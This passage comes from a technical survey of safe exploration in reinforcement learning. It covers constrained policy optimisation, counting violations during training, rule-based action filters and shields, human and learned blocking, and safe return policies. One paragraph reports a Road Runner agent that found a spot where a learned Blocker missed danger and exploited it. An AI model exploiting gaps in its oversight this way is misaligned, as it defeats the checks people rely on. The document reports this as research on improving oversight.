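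CPO starts each update by estimating reward and cost from data collected with the current policy. It then computes the policy change that most increases the estimated reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit d. The average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities can be at most a small δ, because the predictions are reliable only for similar policies. If the new policy's cost, estimated from the collected data, exceeds d, CPO shrinks the step. If no small change would meet the cost limit, it takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost. CPO also recalculates the multiplier from scratch at each update, so the penalty doesn't take 15 updates to adjust.

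Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γm / (1 − γ)²

Here m is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400m. If m were 0.001 falls, the bound would allow 1.4 falls above the limit, so it would be useless for a limit of 0.01.

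CPO has one clear advantage over SARSA in the start cell because it can learn to make a random step off the cliff less likely. Its random moves come from the policy it is adjusting, so an update can lower the probability of that step, while a fixed ε keeps it constant for SARSA.

In some experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. In others, they collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end but overshot or undershot it on the way. With a four-legged robot, the cost was acceptable until the robot learned to run after about 350 updates, then rose faster than the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 in the simpler tasks kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

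The researchers also tried fixed penalties, which are how SARSA learns about danger. On the circle task with the four-legged robot, agents trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 earned high reward but incurred enormous safety costs, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 never learned to earn any reward. A designer who sets a limit doesn't need to find the right coefficient between 1 and 5. But an agent that maximises reward will use up whatever the limit allows. On the cliff grid at ε = 0.005, for example, the mixture of routes causes nearly eight times as many falls as the higher route and saves about half a point per pass.

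### Violations counted during training

*Constrained Policy Optimization* limits expected cost, as does most later work. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety during learning as keeping the expected cost of every policy the agent carries out within the limit. Its method guarantees this with high probability for all episodes together, but the cost of an individual run can still exceed the limit. An agent that falls on exactly 1% of its passes along the cliff meets a 1% limit in every episode, yet it has a 63% chance of falling at least once in its first 100 passes. If a fall is irreversible, the designer needs to limit the probability of falling over the agent's whole life.

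*SHAPO* (2026) instead aims to keep down the total expected cost of all the policies an agent uses during training, while the agent still learns to earn a high reward. It also aims to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce a run with a very high cost. Its method is pessimistic about policy updates whose effects the agent can't yet predict well.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how far an agent exceeds its cost budget, averaged over all of training and expressed as a fraction of the budget. A score of zero means the agent never exceeded it. An agent that stayed on the higher route of the cliff grid at ε = 0.1 would score about 2.3, since it falls 3.3 times per hundred passes against a budget of one. In tests on eight tasks with ten random seeds each, the method P3O learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five tasks. Comparing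 only the finished agents would have missed that P3O also had the largest overshoot on seven of the eight tasks, and that it exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average on a task with a running humanoid.

Mani and colleagues, whose pen-dropping results appeared earlier, also measured the cost incurred during training in a driving simulator. Each collision added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 1.

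| Method | Total cost during training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2,715 | 9% |
| TRPO-PID (Lagrangian) | 2,471 | 8% |
| SauteRL | 10,170 | 8% |
| CRPO | 2,966 | 22% |
| CPO with danger predictions | 1,997 | 47% |

SauteRL adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's input. Mani and colleagues suspect that it did badly because, with such a tight limit, the agent gets no information from this number until after a collision. They think a neural-network agent typically cannot rule out every violation during training, and they expect violations if it has no prior information.

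### Checking the limit against actual behaviour

On-policy valuation has a use here that doesn't depend on its making the agent cautious. If the limit applies to what the agent does in training, the cost estimate has to include the agent's random moves. Suppose a Q-learning agent on the cliff grid also estimates the number of falls under its greedy policy. The greedy route along the edge never leads to a fall, so the estimate is zero and the agent appears to comply. At ε = 0.1, it actually falls on about 24% of passes. The SARSA rule gives the right figure if it uses costs instead of rewards:

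C(s,a) ← C(s,a) + η [c + γC(s′,a′) − C(s,a)]

where c is the cost of the step and a′ is the next action the agent takes. With no discounting and a fall ending the pass, C approaches the expected number of falls on the rest of the pass. The designer can then see that no route complies and lower the exploration rate. The reward estimates can still come from Q-learning, although the agent then needs the cost estimates to keep it off the edge.

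*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports separate costs for data collection and for the policy in tests. For the on-policy methods in its comparison, the two are identical. Its own off-policy method, COX-Q, limits the cost of exploration directly. On tasks where simulated robots must not move too fast, COX-Q kept the training cost near or below the cost limit, and its test cost soon fell almost to zero. The methods it was compared with had higher training costs on one or more tasks because nothing restrained their exploration. On the humanoid task, however, none of those methods learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed limit, so their low costs there are due to poor walking rather than caution.

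Checking a limit on rare events also takes a lot of experience. The agent needs about 3,600 passes, including about 50 falls, to distinguish a fall rate of 1.39% from the permitted 1% by two standard errors. Even an agent that never falls needs about 300 passes to show with 95% confidence that its fall rate is below 1%.

### Filtering actions through safety rules

If the designer already knows which steps lead off the cliff, the agent doesn't have to estimate the danger. *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) uses written rules to filter the actions of an ε-greedy agent. In a road-crossing game, for example, one rule forbids moving up when a car is directly above. In the paper's "guided exploration", the agent picks its random actions only from those the rules allow. "Full guidance" also checks each greedy action and replaces it with a random safe one if it breaks a rule.

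The difference between guided exploration and full guidance matters most at the start of learning. On the cliff grid, when the value table starts at zero, untried steps off the cliff have higher estimated values than moves the agent has already tried, so an agent with guided exploration can still choose to step off. Full guidance with the right rule prevents every fall at any exploration rate.

Such a filter also removes the reason for on-policy caution. Once the agent's random moves can't take it over the cliff, the edge is just a shorter route, and SARSA takes it. Its safety then depends entirely on the filter. If ε = 0.1 and the filter misses one in 20 of the random steps off the cliff, the risk in each cell is the same as at ε = 0.005 without a filter, so SARSA stays on the edge and falls on about 1.4% of passes. On the higher route, with the same filter, it would fall on about 0.2%.

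Nikonova and colleagues tested both versions on the road-crossing game and four Atari games. The agents died less often during training in all five games, but they still died, because the rules covered only the next step. In some positions every move led to a collision, and the agent had to act several steps earlier to avoid reaching those positions. The filtered agents also reached higher maximum scores than plain DQN, for example 3,558 and 3,820 against 2,780 in Ms. Pac-Man. In the road-crossing game, an agent with a collision penalty but no filter did no better than plain DQN.

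*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) deals with danger more than one step ahead. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must always or eventually happen, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm uses both to construct a shield, which blocks any action after which the requirement could no longer be guaranteed. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so it works equally well with SARSA or Q-learning. In the paper's tests, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones.

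The model has to include every way the environment can cause a violation. If it leaves out a gust of wind that can push the agent two cells, the shield will let the agent walk where one such gust could make it fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that some such model is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state, because otherwise nobody could know which actions to allow.

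### Human blocking

A person may recognise a dangerous action on sight even when nobody can write the rules down. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The game carried out a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty for trying the blocked one. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

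The researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe in each game, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but none in Pong or Space Invaders with blocking. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level was the catastrophe, blocking cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

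For comparison, another agent received the penalties without any blocking after the period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, yet it never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers measured how often a blocked agent still attempted them in Pong:

| How the agent picks actions | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning off |
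|---|---|---|
| At random from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

On the cliff grid, random moves cause all of a trained agent's falls. In Pong, removing random moves didn't help while the agent was still learning. Saunders and colleagues attribute its attempts at catastrophic actions to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it, and the network's estimate of the danger drifts. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent learned with A3C, an on-policy method, so learning from its own behaviour didn't make its caution last. A lookup table avoids this problem because updating other entries doesn't change the value stored for a dangerous step.

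The Blocker can make mistakes too, and a learning agent may find them. In Road Runner, the agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual form of this strategy, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

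Training a Blocker takes much more human time if the agent is cautious from the start, because the person has to watch more frames to see each attempted catastrophe. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which comes to a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 frames, collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days.

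Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, reduced this work by first learning a model of the environment and using it to plan. A person blocked dangerous actions for the first 1,000 steps, and a trained blocker then took over. They counted catastrophes during training on a small grid with fire and on the island from the safety gridworlds:

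| Method | Fire grid | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning, then policy gradient | 49 | 100 |
| Planning, then policy gradient, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The blocker in the last row had caught every dangerous action in a separate set of test examples from the island. The robot still entered the water 22 times in training, so a perfect test score after 1,000 steps of learning did not guarantee that the blocker would work in the states the robot later visited.

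A known safe policy can also take over from the agent. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps a running total of the cost in each episode and a pessimistic estimate of how much more the safe policy would incur from the current state. When the agent's choice could push the total over the budget, the safe policy acts instead. With high probability, this keeps every training episode within the budget, while the agent tries riskier behaviour in a learned simulation. The designer has to supply a policy that is safe. If the cost estimate is too low, the safe policy may take over too late to stay within the budget.

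### Keeping a way back

A robot exploring unknown ground may have no list of dangerous actions and nobody to watch it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* instead requires that, whenever someone recalls the robot, it can return home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. The robot starts with a prior belief, which assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work. It plans an outward policy together with a return policy, and it may set out only if the return policy's chance of success, averaged over that belief, is at least the safety level.

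The paper shows that simpler definitions fail. Listing safe and unsafe actions doesn't work, because an action may be harmless once and fatal if repeated. Requiring that a way back exist in every possible world isn't enough either, because the robot may not know which world it is in. If the way back is north in one world and west in another, the robot may pick the wrong one.

Averaging the possible worlds into one is also a mistake. Suppose a door behind the robot is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged world, each push on the door has a 50% chance of success, so the robot will eventually get through if it keeps trying. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck for good.

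The researchers simulated a rover on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares, using a height map from orbit as the prior belief. The rover couldn't climb slopes steeper than 5 degrees. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much it had reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, in units of entropy:

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
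| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement explored least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average world did equally badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. These figures depend on the height map being roughly right. If the rover's belief rules out loose sand that is actually there, the rover may plan to return across that sand. A level of 0.98 also gives only modest safety over a long mission, since a rover that took the full 2% risk on each of 50 separate outings would have a 36% chance of returning from all of them.

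*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, the later rover study that required both safety and a way back, relies on heights changing smoothly from place to place. This assumption led its rover to exclude some safe ground near a crater, where it had too little data to be confident. A sudden drop would be a more serious problem, because smooth ground nearby would lead the rover to expect no drop.

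### Exploration by analogy

An agent can sometimes learn about a dangerous place by practising in a safe one. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. If a step has the same effect on both ropes, practice on the low one shows what will happen on the high one.

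The ASE algorithm starts with a set of state–action pairs that the designer guarantees to be safe. The designer also specifies which pairs are analogous and gives an upper bound on the difference between their outcome probabilities. ASE identifies the unknown actions on the most promising route to the goal and practises analogous actions inside the safe set. It adds a new pair to the set only when it has established that every possible outcome leaves a safe way back. With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and eventually does nearly as well as the best safe policy.

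This guarantee needs two further pieces of knowledge. The designer must tell the agent which actions are immediately dangerous, so that it only has to discover those that lead to danger later. The agent also needs a lower limit on the probability of any possible outcome. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.1, then 44 tries leave less than a 1% chance of missing any particular one. If an outcome can be as rare as 0.01, the same confidence takes 459 tries, and without a lower limit no number of tries would be enough. A false analogy is more dangerous, because extra practice doesn't reveal it. If the high rope sways in the wind and the low one doesn't, practice on the low rope makes the walker more certain of a wrong prediction.

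Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by danger and in a simple platform game. They gave the ordinary exploration methods the same analogies, but didn't require those methods to stay in the safe set. The numbers of unsafe states are averages over training:

| Method | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
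| ASE | 0 | 0 |

R-Max explores everything it hasn't tried often enough, while MBIE concentrates on states that may lie on a good route. The researchers also built versions of R-Max and ε-greedy that could take only actions from the growing safe set. Neither version reached an unsafe state, although the ε-greedy one still explored at random. In these tests, their unguided exploration led them to take many more poor actions than ASE before they learned a good policy.
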